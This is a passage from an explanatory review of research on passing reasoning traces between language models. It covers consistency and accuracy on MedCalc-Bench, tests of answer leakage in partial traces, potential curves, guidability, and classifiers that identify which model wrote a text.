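| From OpenT | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| From OSS | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| From QwQ | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| From DAPO | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Ensemble QwQ + DAPO / OSS | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Ensemble QwQ + OSS / DAPO | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
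| Ensemble QwQ + OpenT / OSS | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

The best average accuracy, 0.40, is 11 points above the empty baseline, while consistency rose by up to 41 points. Almost all of the accuracy gain came from the two smallest models. With the first ensemble's traces, NRR gained 29 points and OpenT gained 19, while QwQ gained 5, DAPO gained 2, and OSS lost 4. No trace in the table raised OSS above the 0.45 it scored with no reasoning.

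On Instruction Induction, the average BERTScore was 0.55 with an empty trace and between 0.57 and 0.61 with transferred or ensembled traces that no longer stated the answer. The non-empty traces again scored higher, but their scores are too close together to show much about which provider is best.

According to the project page, no method improves accuracy for every pair of models in the medical results. Pal and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning can raise a model's consistency without changing its average accuracy, and that human raters tended to prefer consistent traces more than accurate ones.

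### Weak providers pull strong receivers down

Traces from NRR and OpenT most clearly harmed the accuracy of the models that read them. OSS got 45 per cent of the medical items right with an empty trace, 24 per cent after reading NRR's reasoning and 26 per cent after reading OpenT's. DAPO fell from 38 per cent to 25 per cent when it read OpenT's. Both models could already answer more items correctly without these traces, so they would have done better by ignoring them.

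Wrong final answers explain only part of the harm. When OSS and QwQ read NRR's full traces, including the final answers, they scored 0.21 and 0.22. Removing the answers raised these scores to 0.24 and 0.30, still well below what either model scored alone. The remaining harm must have come from errors elsewhere in the traces, such as a wrong formula, a value from the wrong part of the notes or an arithmetic slip.

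Li and Goyal (2025) found a similar weakness in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*. They let a model start reasoning about a problem it could solve, then inserted part of its own reasoning about an unrelated problem. To succeed, the model had to notice the irrelevant text and return to the original problem. On mathematics problems that all 15 of their open models could solve every time, average accuracy fell from 100 to 74.9 per cent.

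Stronger models weren't generally better at recovering. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest mathematics score of the 15 models but recovered in only 33.4 per cent of cases, while the smaller Qwen3-1.7B recovered in 98.4 per cent. QwQ, which was also in Pal and colleagues' experiment, recovered in 79.7 per cent. In mathematics the inserted text had nothing to do with the question, which should make it easier to reject than a plausible but faulty medical calculation. A capable model therefore can't be relied on to reject bad reasoning, and its agreement with a trace is weak evidence that the trace is right.

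Models mostly lack the formula they need on MedCalc-Bench, which is a plausible explanation for both the gains and the losses. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* reports an experiment that added the relevant formula and scoring rules to each question. Accuracy rose from 51.9 to 81.5 per cent for GLM-4.6V, and from 36.0 to 85.5 per cent for GLM-4.7 on a smaller sample. Adding step-by-step guidance as well raised GLM-4.6V's accuracy by only half a point and slightly lowered GLM-4.7's.

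A trace from a strong provider can supply that formula to a small receiver. Pal and colleagues' results fit this account, since OpenT's score rose from 0.18 to 0.44 when it was given OSS's trace. If this account is right, the trace carried a general pattern, but a standard one that doctors can look up. A weak provider can just as easily supply a wrong formula, and a receiver that follows it will give up a better one. The published averages can't confirm this account because they don't separate mistakes in the formula from mistakes in reading the notes.

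### How much of the agreement is on wrong answers

The following bound doesn't come from Pal and colleagues, but it follows from their averages. Let a_i and a_j be the accuracies of two models that read the same traces. They can't both be right more often than the less accurate of them is right, and the smaller of two numbers is never more than their average:

share of items where both are right ≤ min(a_i, a_j) ≤ (a_i + a_j) / 2

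Each of the five models appears in four of the ten pairs, so averaging the right-hand side over all pairs gives the models' average accuracy, which was at most about 40 per cent. If consistency was 66 per cent and both models were right on at most 40 per cent of items, they agreed on a wrong answer on at least 26 per cent. An agreed answer was then right at most 40 / 66, or about 61 per cent, of the time.

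The true share of wrong agreement is probably higher. The 26-point figure is exact only if both models in a pair are right whenever one is. It also combines the highest consistency in the table with the highest accuracy, whether or not the same trace produced both.

The bound applies to the 66 per cent agreement rate, not to the rise from 25 per cent. The models may already have agreed on many wrong answers without a shared trace, and the averages don't show how many. Agreement could still be somewhat informative, since an agreed answer could have been right up to 61 per cent of the time, compared with about 40 per cent for a typical answer. But a scientist who treated agreement between these models as confirmation would have been wrong at least 39 per cent of the time.

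Pal and colleagues similarly warn that reasoning which transfers well between models may also reinforce their shared mistakes, and that combining traces from several models can affect accuracy unpredictably. They say both problems matter most in fields such as healthcare and law, and they advise caution about taking new insights from such explanations.

### Some "wrong" answers may be right

All these accuracy figures depend on MedCalc-Bench's reference answers, many of which are doubtful. The benchmark's creators used GPT-3.5 to match patients with questions and GPT-4 to extract the facts, then computed the answers with scripts. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) used several runs of a newer model to recompute the answers from the notes, and concluded that at least 27 per cent of the test answers were probably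 wrong or impossible to compute.

Doctors then worked through 50 of the most disputed items without seeing either answer. Their answers agreed with the original in 20 per cent of cases and with the new one in 74 per cent. Ye and colleagues chose these items for their large disagreements, so the 20 per cent is not an estimate for the benchmark as a whole. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* found more than 20 errors in the scripts, including a misspelt variable name that removed the points for liver disease from every patient who had it.

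Two models that agree on an answer marked wrong may therefore both be right. As a rough calculation, suppose that 27 of the 100 items have faulty reference answers and that the models' 40 correct answers all fall among the other 73. Their accuracy on sound items is then about 55 per cent. If they are equally accurate on the faulty items, they would agree on wrong answers in at least 11 per cent of all items instead of 26. The figure would be higher than 11 if some of the faulty items have no correct answer, because any answer to those items is wrong.

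After Pal and colleagues finished their main analysis, the benchmark's creators released a corrected version. The researchers repeated the analysis on the items that appeared in both versions and found that the trends in consistency hardly changed. They took this to confirm that poor reference answers had not produced their results. But the formula for consistency doesn't use reference answers, so correcting them can't change how often two models agree on a given item. The repeat does show that the trends hold on a somewhat different set of items, but it doesn't show how much the accuracy figures would change.

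The scoring rule also affects the results. MedCalc-Bench accepts a calculated value within 5 per cent of the reference, so it would accept anything from 64.6 to 71.4 for the woman whose clearance is 68. Pal and colleagues required an exact match, so a model that rounds differently can count as wrong, and as disagreeing with a model that did the same calculation.

### Too few items and too much family resemblance

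Each accuracy in the table comes from 100 questions. For a receiver with an accuracy of 0.40, the standard error (the typical size of the chance variation) is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or about 5 points. OSS's fall from 0.45 to 0.24 is far too large to be chance. The gaps between the three ensembles could be chance, and so could the one-point gap between the best ensemble and traces from OSS alone. Averaging over five receivers reduces the uncertainty less than it would if each had answered different questions, because all five answered the same 100.

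The receivers also resemble each other, since four of the five appear to descend from Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The fifth, OSS, clearly comes from elsewhere. Li and Goyal state that QwQ-32B started from a Qwen2.5 model. OpenThoughts' model card *OpenThinker-7B* (2025) lists Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the model's starting point, with further training on traces by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. NRR and DAPO also seem to descend from Qwen, judging by their full names, Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B and DAPO-Qwen-32B.

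Models with a common ancestor may have learned the same formulas, including wrong ones, and the same phrasing. If QwQ's trace leaves out a step that every Qwen model fills in the same way, DAPO and OpenT will reach QwQ's answer, while an unrelated model might not. In six of the ten pairs, both models descend from Qwen, so average consistency could be higher than it would be among five unrelated models.

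Some traces also improved the accuracy of models from a different family. With OSS's traces, OpenT's accuracy rose from 0.18 to 0.44 and DAPO's from 0.38 to 0.44, which is hard to attribute to a habit that only Qwen models share. OSS did not benefit from QwQ's or DAPO's traces, scoring 0.39 with either, slightly below its score with no trace. All five models date from 2025 and are far smaller than current commercial systems, so whether larger models would follow each other's traces to the same extent is untested.

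### The provider still has an advantage

Pal and colleagues separated the pairs of models that included the trace's provider from the pairs in which neither model wrote it. Pairs with the provider agreed more often. Any given provider is in four of the ten pairs, so an average over all ten overstates how well a trace works for other models. The problem is greater for ensembles. When QwQ and DAPO write and OSS chooses, only one of the ten pairs, NRR and OpenT, excludes all three.

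*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found a similar gap with a different method. A judge model tried to predict another model's answers with and without a trace. Traces from a Llama model improved the judge's predictions of that model's answers by 24.0 points. The same traces improved its predictions of other models' answers by 18.2 points on average, so about three quarters of the benefit carried over. The study concludes that most of what makes a trace informative relates to the task, and a smaller part is specific to the model that wrote it.

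That estimate complements Pal and colleagues' result, but the two experiments measure different things. The judge had to guess what another model would answer and did not have to solve the problem well. A trace could help it by revealing an error that many models make, so the 18.2 points may come from shared errors as well as general patterns.

### What remains after the answer is gone

Removing the stated answer from the traces affected some receivers much more than others. On the medical items, NRR's score fell from 0.39 to 0.26 with OSS's traces, from 0.41 to 0.34 with QwQ's, and from 0.38 to 0.31 with DAPO's. NRR, the smallest model, had evidently copied some of its correct answers from the full traces. OpenT's score with OSS's traces rose from 0.40 to 0.44 when the answers were removed, which is within chance variation.

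OpenT may have reached its result by following the method or by reconstructing the answer from what was left of the trace. o4-mini was instructed to delete sentences that directly stated the answer and to keep everything else word for word, including intermediate results. Suppose a trace for the woman of 60 reads: "The formula gives (80 × 72) / (72 × 1.0) = 80. She is a woman, so multiply by 0.85. Her clearance is 68." Without its last sentence, the trace still contains 80 and 0.85, so a receiver can multiply them to get 68 without knowing where the 80 came from or why the formula divides by 72.

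## Does the trace carry a method or only the answer?

Cutting a trace off early is a cleaner test for copying than deleting the stated answer from a finished trace. If a receiver succeeds with only the part of a trace written before the provider reached the answer, it can't have copied that answer.

### Ten prefixes of the same trace

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, gave traces from three providers to four receivers. The providers were two versions of Qwen3-4B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The receivers were Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-1.7B, SmolLM3-3B and R1-Llama-8B, a Llama model that learned from traces by DeepSeek-R1. The models worked on three kinds of problem:

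- **AIME**, an American mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Working alone, the providers solved 70 to 84 per cent of the problems and the receivers 16 to 46 per cent.
- **MMLU-Pro**, a set of multiple-choice questions with up to ten options, many of which depend on factual knowledge.
- **ZebraLogic**, a set of puzzles in which clues determine the name, phone model and other attributes that belong to each of several houses. The answer is the complete table.

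The researchers split each trace at sentence boundaries into ten parts of roughly equal length. The first prefix contained the first part, the second contained the first two, and so on up to the whole trace. They gave each receiver every prefix in two modes. In force-answer mode, they closed the reasoning and added a phrase asking for the final answer immediately. In free-generation mode, they left the reasoning open so the receiver could continue it before answering. They took five samples per prefix in each mode and used the most common answer.

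Suppose a prefix for the 60-year-old woman stops after "(140 − 60) × 72 / (72 × 1.0), times 0.85 for women". It contains the whole method but not the result. In free-generation mode, a receiver can write out the arithmetic and reach 68. In force-answer mode, it must answer without writing out the arithmetic, so it may fail. Failure in force-answer mode is therefore poor evidence that a prefix lacks a method.

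With complete traces, the receivers nearly matched the providers. The average gap was 0.17 percentage points on AIME, 0.46 on MMLU-Pro and 3.63 on ZebraLogic, where some of the remaining errors were answers in the wrong format. For a model like SmolLM3-3B, which solved only 10 per cent of the ZebraLogic puzzles on its own, this was a large improvement. But a complete trace normally contains the answer, so shorter prefixes are a better test of whether the trace carries a method.

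### When the receiver has to answer at once

For each trace, Cheng and colleagues found the first prefix that stated the correct final answer and compared it with the first prefix at which each receiver answered correctly. They counted only runs in which the provider was right and the receiver answered correctly at least once.

| Benchmark | Forced answers: first success came before the full answer appeared | Free generation: first success came before the full answer appeared |
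|---|---|---|
| AIME | 5.5% | 88.11% |
| MMLU-Pro | 64.4% | no figure given |
| ZebraLogic | 40.1% | 77.1% |

On AIME, 94.5 per cent of the first correct forced answers came at or after the point of leakage. The four receivers also improved at nearly the same rate as the prefix grew, although their own abilities differ widely. Both findings suggest that the receivers were copying the answer from the trace. A competition problem usually takes many steps, and a small model that can't write those steps down has little to use besides the leaked answer.

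On MMLU-Pro, by contrast, the receivers' scores already differed before they had read any of the trace, and their ranking changed little as the prefix grew. The receivers achieved 64.4 per cent of their first successes before the answer appeared in the text, and their own knowledge is the most likely source of many of these. Luck probably contributed too, since a random guess among ten options is right one time in ten and each new prefix gave the receiver another try.

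In ZebraLogic, a trace usually fills in the table gradually, so checking only for the complete table is too crude. Cheng and colleagues therefore also counted individual cells, such as the phone model in house 2. At their first correct forced answer, receivers had seen 82.8 per cent of the cells on average, so completing the table required some inference, but not much.

The leakage measurements are fairly trustworthy. For MMLU-Pro and ZebraLogic, a language model searched the text for the answer, and its results matched a manual check in all 50 examples from each benchmark. For AIME, a program searched for the correct answer as a standalone number. If the answer was 12 and the trace had already used 12 for some other reason, the program would record a leak too early. Such errors would make forced answers look more dependent on leakage than they are, but they would make the free-generation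 result look weaker than it is.

### When the receiver can keep reasoning

When receivers could continue the reasoning, 88.11 per cent of their first successes on AIME came before the answer had appeared in the trace, so copying can't explain them. It also can't explain their first successes on ZebraLogic, which came when they had seen only 37.7 per cent of the cells, less than half as many as in force-answer mode.

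The prefix may not have caused all of them, because the receivers could solve some AIME problems unaided and the 88.11 per cent seems to include those. To exclude them, Cheng and colleagues ran a second analysis that kept only cases where the receiver failed without a prefix but succeeded with one before the answer had leaked. They found 494 such cases.

If all 494 cases come from runs on correct traces, a partial trace turned failure into success without leakage in roughly 59 per cent of those runs. AIME has 30 problems a year across two papers, so the three years in the study make 90 problems. The providers' scores correspond to 208 correct traces, and four receivers read each one, which gives 832 runs.

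Some of the 494 could still be due to chance. A receiver that finds the right answer in one or two attempts out of five can easily get the vote wrong without a prefix and right with one of the next several prefixes, even if the added text is useless. Repeating the no-prefix condition as many times as there were prefixes would have shown how often this happens.

### What the useful prefixes contained

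Cheng and colleagues sorted the 494 prefixes by the kind of help each gave. Approach-level help sets up a way to attack the problem, such as a representation, an equation or a division into cases. Derivation-level help is concrete progress, such as a derived equation or a partial calculation. The two were almost equally common, with 235 approach-level prefixes (47.57 per cent) and 234 derivation-level ones (47.37 per cent). The other 25 were mixed or unclear.

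Two problems that R1-Llama-8B solved with help from gpt-oss-20b show the difference between a prefix that gives an approach and one that gives a derivation. In the first, two players take turns removing 1 or 4 tokens from a stack, and the task is to find the stack sizes for which the second player can force a win. The prefix gave the rule that a stack of n tokens is losing for the player to move if stacks of n − 1 and n − 4 are both winning, but R1-Llama-8B still had to work out the pattern. In the second, three whole numbers a, b and c add up to 300 and also satisfy a longer equation. The prefix had already done much of the work by using a standard identity to turn that equation into 100(ab + bc + ca) − abc = 2,000,000.

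The even split is approximate. Another model, deepseek-v4-flash, assigned the labels from the problem and the prefix, and the researchers agreed with 42 of the 50 labels they checked. The true shares could therefore differ by several points, so it is safer to conclude only that both kinds of help were common.

### Early agreement is often wrong

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether agreement between receivers could indicate that a provider had written enough. Their simplest rule stopped at the first prefix on which all the receivers gave the same answer, and accepted that answer. On AIME in force-answer mode, its accuracy was 26.95 points below the provider's with two receivers and 11.93 points below with four. A stricter rule required the same answer on two prefixes in a row. With four receivers, its accuracy was 1.51 points above the provider's, but it used about 82 per cent of the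 provider's reasoning.

The timing suggests why the stricter rule worked. With four receivers, 91.67 per cent of the lasting agreements came after the answer had leaked, compared with 66.89 per cent of the first agreements. In force-answer mode, reliable agreement mostly meant that the receivers had all read the same number. With the simpler rule, free generation allowed earlier stopping with a smaller loss.

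### The potential of a partial trace

Ten prefixes give only a coarse picture of where a trace becomes useful. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, a study from Apple, measured this more finely. They defined the potential of a partial trace c for a problem x as the probability that a model which continues from c ends with the correct answer y*:

potential(c; x) = P(y = y* | x, c)

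Nobody can compute this probability exactly, because a model can continue a trace in far too many ways. The researchers therefore let the model finish the same partial trace 128 times and counted the correct answers:

estimated potential = (1/128) × Σ 1[y_n = y*]

If 32 of the 128 continuations are right, the estimated potential is 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.04. Repeating this at successive points along the trace gives a potential curve. A part that raises the curve gets the model past something it often gets wrong. Where the curve stays flat, the model may still need the text, such as a long multiplication, but it can reliably produce it on its own.

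Bachmann and colleagues proved that the potential rises on average, or at least doesn't fall, along traces that end correctly. They take this as reflecting the intuition that a chain of thought accumulates evidence. The result depends on looking only at successful traces, as an example shows. Suppose a model has a potential of 0.5 on the woman's clearance. Of the runs that will end correctly, 80 per cent write "× 0.85" next, and of the runs that will end wrongly, 20 per cent do. By Bayes' rule, the potential after "× 0.85" is

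(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

and after any other continuation it is 0.2. Among the correct runs, the average is now 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so it has risen. Among all runs it is still 0.5. The theorem would hold in the same way for a token that merely tends to appear in successful runs, so a rising average is no sign that the text explains anything.

The potential also doesn't show whether a trace contains a method or only an answer. A trace that consists only of "68" has a potential close to 1 if the model copies it. Bachmann and colleagues describe a similar problem with traces they built by repeatedly sampling several possible next chunks and keeping the one with the highest potential. They note that with an unlimited number of candidates, this procedure could select a lucky guess at the answer.

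### Insights, tangents, jumps and lucky guesses

Individual curves were much less smooth than the average in the theorem. Bachmann and colleagues describe four patterns and illustrate them with traces from small Qwen models on AIME problems.

An **insight** is a sharp rise in potential at a step that a person would also find important. In one problem, Bob lists 2,024 sets of whole numbers according to a rule. The trace turns this into an equation in which different powers of 2 add up to 2,024. The potential of Qwen2.5-7B rose when the trace used the fact that a number's binary form determines those powers: 2,024 = 1,024 + 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8.

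A **tangent** is a line of reasoning that lowers the potential. On a geometry problem about a box, the same model tried a well-known inequality between two kinds of average. The inequality was true, but its bound was too loose to solve the problem. This run recovered, but many other continuations from that point did not.

A **jump** is a sharp rise at a point in the text that looks trivial to a person. In the problem with 2,024 sets, the last big rise came at the word "corresponding". The researchers suspect that this word prompts the model to write down the actual numbers, because without it the model tended to continue with unnecessary calculations and get them wrong. A mathematician would learn nothing from the word, and its effect may be specific to Qwen2.5-7B.

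A **lucky guess** appears as a curve that stays near zero until the very end. For example, Qwen3-0.6B wrote a long passage that seemed relevant to its problem, then answered 80, which was correct but didn't follow from anything before it. The trace included a statement that the reasoning didn't support the number.

To count these patterns, the researchers divided each correct AIME 2024 trace into 20 chunks and left out problems that the model always solved. They defined an insight as a rise in potential of more than 40 points in one step, excluding the last two steps, and a tangent as a fall of at least 30 points over one or more steps. If the potential was below 5 per cent at the second-to-last point, they counted a late spike, which they treated as a guess. A curve was steady if it never fell by more than 10 points in one step.

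| Model | Insights | Late spikes | Tangents | Steady curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40% | 20% | 5% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 14% | 9.5% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 46% | 6% | 33% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 37% | 5% | 40% | 17% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (reasoning model) | 55% | 10% | 41% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning model) | 36% | 0% | 18% | 36% |

The "insights" column gives an upper limit on insights in the everyday sense, because the rule counts any early rise of 40 points, including jumps. Only a person who reads the trace can tell the two apart. The last column probably makes the curves look rougher than they are. Near a potential of 0.5, the difference between two estimates has a standard error of about 6 points, so over 15 or 20 steps chance alone would more often than not produce a fall of over 10 points, though a rise of 40 points is far too large to be chance.

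The model's difficulties also differed from a person's. In another problem, a woman walks 9 kilometres at two different speeds, stopping at a coffee shop each time, and the task is to find how long a third walk takes. Setting up and solving the equations for her speed raised the potential of a small Qwen2.5 model only slightly. It rose more when the trace substituted the speed to find the length of the coffee stop and added two numbers. A student who used the potential curve to find the hard part of the problem would look in the wrong place.

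### Handing a fifth of a trace to a weaker model

If a trace is useful because of its insights, a weaker model should benefit from the beginning of a stronger model's trace. Bachmann and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B partial traces from Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025. The first 20 per cent of a trace was enough to clearly improve its accuracy, and it solved problems it had previously failed. It gained more from Qwen3-32B, which belongs to the same model family, but it also gained from gpt-oss-20b, whose traces look quite different.

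A similar effect appeared with Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B, which don't write long traces. These models received part of the tidy solution that Qwen3-235B wrote after it finished thinking. The benefit therefore didn't require the long search with its dead ends.

Leakage of the answer is unlikely to account for most of the gain at 20 per cent. Li and Goyal took the first 20 per cent of traces that three strong models wrote for difficult mathematics problems. Between 2.6 and 11.0 per cent of these prefixes already contained the answer, depending on which receiver they had chosen the problems for. A prefix without the answer can still contain a decisive intermediate result.

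### Problems the receiver can't solve alone

Li and Goyal reached a much more pessimistic conclusion from their own test of partial traces, which they call guidability. For each of ten receivers, they chose mathematics problems that the receiver solved at most once in eight attempts. They then began the receiver's reasoning with 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of a correct trace by DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B or QwQ-32B and let the receiver continue.

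On problems this hard for all ten receivers, none averaged more than 9.2 per cent. On problems chosen separately for each receiver, the averages ranged from 19.7 to 35.0 per cent, but 18.6 per cent of the prefixes already contained the answer. The table shows four receivers, each on its own set of problems. The R1-Qwen models, like R1-Llama-8B, were trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces.

| Receiver | Solved with 20% of the trace | Answer already in that 20% | Solved with 80% of the trace | Answer already in that 80% |
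|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 14.6% | 7.7% | 43.0% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18.2% | 5.8% | 42.8% | 33.8% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 20.8% | 5.4% | 49.7% | 34.8% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 14.2% | 3.8% | 31.2% | 22.6% |

With 80 per cent of the trace, R1-Qwen-1.5B solved fewer problems than there were prefixes containing the answer, so it must sometimes have failed even when the prefix contained the right answer. With 20 per cent of the trace, at least 12.4 per cent of Qwen3-1.7B's runs succeeded without a leaked answer, even if every leaked answer led to a success. But the selection rule allowed a success rate of up to 12.5 per cent with no help, so the prefix may have added little. The corresponding figure for R1-Llama-8B is 15.4 per cent, which is harder to explain without some help from the trace.

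Li and Goyal also made seven models answer programming problems immediately after the prefix, much as Cheng and colleagues did in force-answer mode. Further reasoning made almost no difference for two small models, DeepScaleR-1.5B and DeepMath-1.5B. DeepScaleR-1.5B, for example, averaged 37.3 per cent with further reasoning and 36.7 per cent without it. OpenThinker3-1.5B improved from 35.1 to 49.4 per cent with further reasoning, so some receivers can build on partial code, while others apparently just use what is there.

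These results seem to conflict with those of Cheng and colleagues, and the choice of receivers can't fully explain why, since both studies used Qwen3-1.7B and R1-Llama-8B. Much of the apparent conflict arises because the figures measure different things. The 88.11 per cent on AIME is the share of successes that came before the answer appeared, while the 9.2 per cent is a success rate. A receiver could succeed rarely and still have nearly all its successes come before the answer appeared.

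The two studies also used different problems. Cheng and colleagues classed a receiver as unable to solve a problem if a single vote over five samples gave the wrong answer, which includes many problems it can only just solve. Li and Goyal excluded most of those. They also averaged over all prefix lengths, while Cheng and colleagues counted a run as a success if any prefix worked. When Li and Goyal used problems that the receiver always solved alone, it succeeded with a partial trace 98 to 100 per cent of the time, so unfamiliar text was not the main obstacle.

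Together, the studies suggest that a partial trace helps most with problems the receiver can nearly solve. The trace can supply a missing idea, but the receiver must still be able to carry out the rest. Bachmann and colleagues' result for Qwen3-0.6B fits this only loosely, because the model is very weak for AIME and they didn't sort the problems by how often it solved them unaided.

### Does it help if the models are related?

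The studies also disagree about whether a receiver makes better use of a trace from its own family. *Reasoning Relay* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 5,000 questions from MATH, a set of high-school and college-level problems. It used ordinary chat models that reason step by step when asked, not large reasoning models. Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-70B began the solutions, and Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.1-8B finished them.

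Lu and colleagues added up the log-probabilities that the provider had assigned to its own tokens and cut the trace at 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the total, rather than by length. A token with probability 0.1 counts about 22 times as much as one with probability 0.9, so the cuts depend mainly on where the provider assigned low probabilities.

| Provider → receiver | Receiver alone | After 25% | After 50% | After 75% |
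|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4B → Gemma-1B | 36.28% | 41.76% | 49.86% | 55.26% |
| Gemma-4B → Llama-8B | 47.76% | 43.60% | 53.24% | 63.80% |
| Llama-70B → Llama-8B | 47.76% | 42.18% | 46.26% | 50.06% |
| Llama-70B → Gemma-1B | 36.28% | 36.16% | 38.50% | 41.98% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that family alignment "plays a decisive role". Their figures don't support this well, because the best result, 63.80 per cent, came from a Gemma provider and a Llama receiver. With the longest prefixes, replacing Llama-70B with Gemma-4B as the provider raised both receivers' accuracy by similar amounts, 13.3 points for Gemma and 13.7 for Llama. Gemma-4B was also more accurate on its own in this experiment, at 68.06 per cent against Llama-70B's 60.80.

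With the shortest prefixes, the same replacement helped the Gemma receiver by 5.6 points and the Llama receiver by 1.4. There may be a family advantage of a few points early in a trace, when the receiver still has most of the work to do. This would agree with Bachmann and colleagues' finding at 20 per cent. However, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b differ in more than family, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of family.

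Li and Goyal found no such advantage. Qwen3-1.7B learned partly from Qwen3-235B, yet it solved 25.6 per cent of its hard problems with that model's partial traces and 33.4 per cent with DeepSeek-R1's. DeepSeek-R1 was the most useful provider for seven of the ten receivers, including some that had learned from other models. The set of problems differed somewhat between providers, but here too the provider seems to matter more than its relation to the receiver.

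The short prefixes in Lu and colleagues' experiment also lowered accuracy. Llama-8B solved 47.76 per cent of the questions alone but only 43.60 and 42.18 per cent after reading the first quarter of another model's solution. One likely reason is that the researchers passed on both right and wrong solutions, whereas Li and Goyal used correct reasoning as guidance. Lu and colleagues also put the partial solution in the user's message, which was a clumsier handover than presenting it as the receiver's own reasoning. The gains after reading 75 per cent of a solution are hard to interpret because the researchers report no check for whether the prefix gave away the answer and took only one continuation per prefix.

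### A method for the same problem

The best evidence that a trace can carry a method comes from the approach-level prefixes on AIME. In those cases the receiver had failed alone, and the prefix mainly gave it a way to proceed without containing the answer. The gains from the first fifth of a trace also support this. Lu and colleagues' longer prefixes are weaker evidence because they may leak the answer, and forced answers on AIME are not evidence that a method was transferred.

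In all of these experiments, however, the receiver answered the same problem as the provider, so none of them tested new cases. The equation 100(ab + bc + ca) − abc = 2,000,000 saves a receiver several steps, but it is useless if the three numbers add up to 200.

Even with an approach-level prefix, it is unclear what the receiver has learned. In the token game, the losing stacks are 0, 2, 5, 7, 10, 12 and all other numbers that leave a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by 5. One receiver might understand that a stack is losing when every move from it leads to a winning one. Another might learn only the remainders. Both would solve this problem, but if the players could remove 1 or 3 tokens instead, the losing stacks would be the even numbers, and only the first receiver would find them.

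## Which parts of a trace are peculiar to the model that wrote it?

Two models can solve the token game with the same correct rule and still write traces that are easy to tell apart. One might list the small stacks in order, while the other tries a few at random and writes "wait" every few lines. These idiosyncratic patterns don't make the rule any less general. A reader who wants the rule has to know which parts of the trace to ignore, and whether the model's habits have affected the rule itself.

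### Recognising the writer

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, measured how recognisable a model's writing is by training a classifier to name the model that wrote a reply. They gave several models the same prompts and collected 11,000 replies from each, using 10,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. If the models all wrote alike, the classifier would do no better than chance.

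The classifier identified which of five models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) had written a text 97.1 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 20 per cent. For four small open models, it was between 88 and 99 per cent accurate even when the training and test prompts came from different datasets. Models from the same family were harder to tell apart. The classifier was right 59.8 per cent of the time for four sizes of Qwen2.5, where guessing would give 25 per cent.

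To locate the signal, the researchers altered the replies in several ways and trained a new classifier on each altered version.

| Text the classifier saw | Five chat models (guessing: 20%) | Four small open models (guessing: 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original replies | 97.1% | 96.3% |
| Words only, in random order | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Letters only, in random order | 39.1% | 38.6% |
| Formatting only | 73.1% | 77.7% |
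| Paraphrase by another model | 91.4% | 92.2% |
| Translation into Chinese | 91.8% | 92.7% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% | 57.5% |

Much of the signal is vocabulary, since the classifier did well even with the words in random order. GPT-4o often wrote "certainly" and "such as", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". But accuracy stayed above 90 per cent when the replies were paraphrased or translated, even though paraphrasing replaces many of those phrases and translation replaces all of them. Sun and colleagues conclude that the meaning of the replies also identifies the writer. *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026), a study of similar signatures in models that handle images, cites other authorship studies in which the signal remained after paraphrase or translation.

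"Meaning" here includes the choice of facts, their order and the amount of detail. A good paraphrase keeps all three, and models differ in each. When Sun and colleagues asked a language model to compare replies, it described GPT-4o's as detailed and Claude's as concise. A one-paragraph summary removes much of that difference, which probably explains why accuracy fell so far.

So the signal lies partly in content, but not necessarily in what the text claims about the problem. Suppose one model always checks the units before it calculates a patient's creatinine clearance, and another always starts with the patient's body mass index. A classifier could identify which model wrote each trace every time, even though both traces state the Cockcroft-Gault formula correctly. An authorship test that detects an idiosyncratic pattern somewhere in a text doesn't show that the text lacks a general one.

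Sun and colleagues tested chat replies, not reasoning traces. A model has less freedom over what to include in a clearance calculation than in a recipe, which may make its traces harder to recognise. But traces are long, and the classifiers improved with more text up to about 256 tokens. Traces are probably recognisable too, though the 97.1 per cent figure doesn't apply to them.

### Habits that spread through training

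A habit can start in one model and become common as other models are trained on its output. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two unrelated base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5 per cent to 59.8 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The researchers also fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on Llama's replies and another on Gemma's. The classifier told these copies apart with 98.9 per cent accuracy, so each had picked up the style of the model it was trained on.

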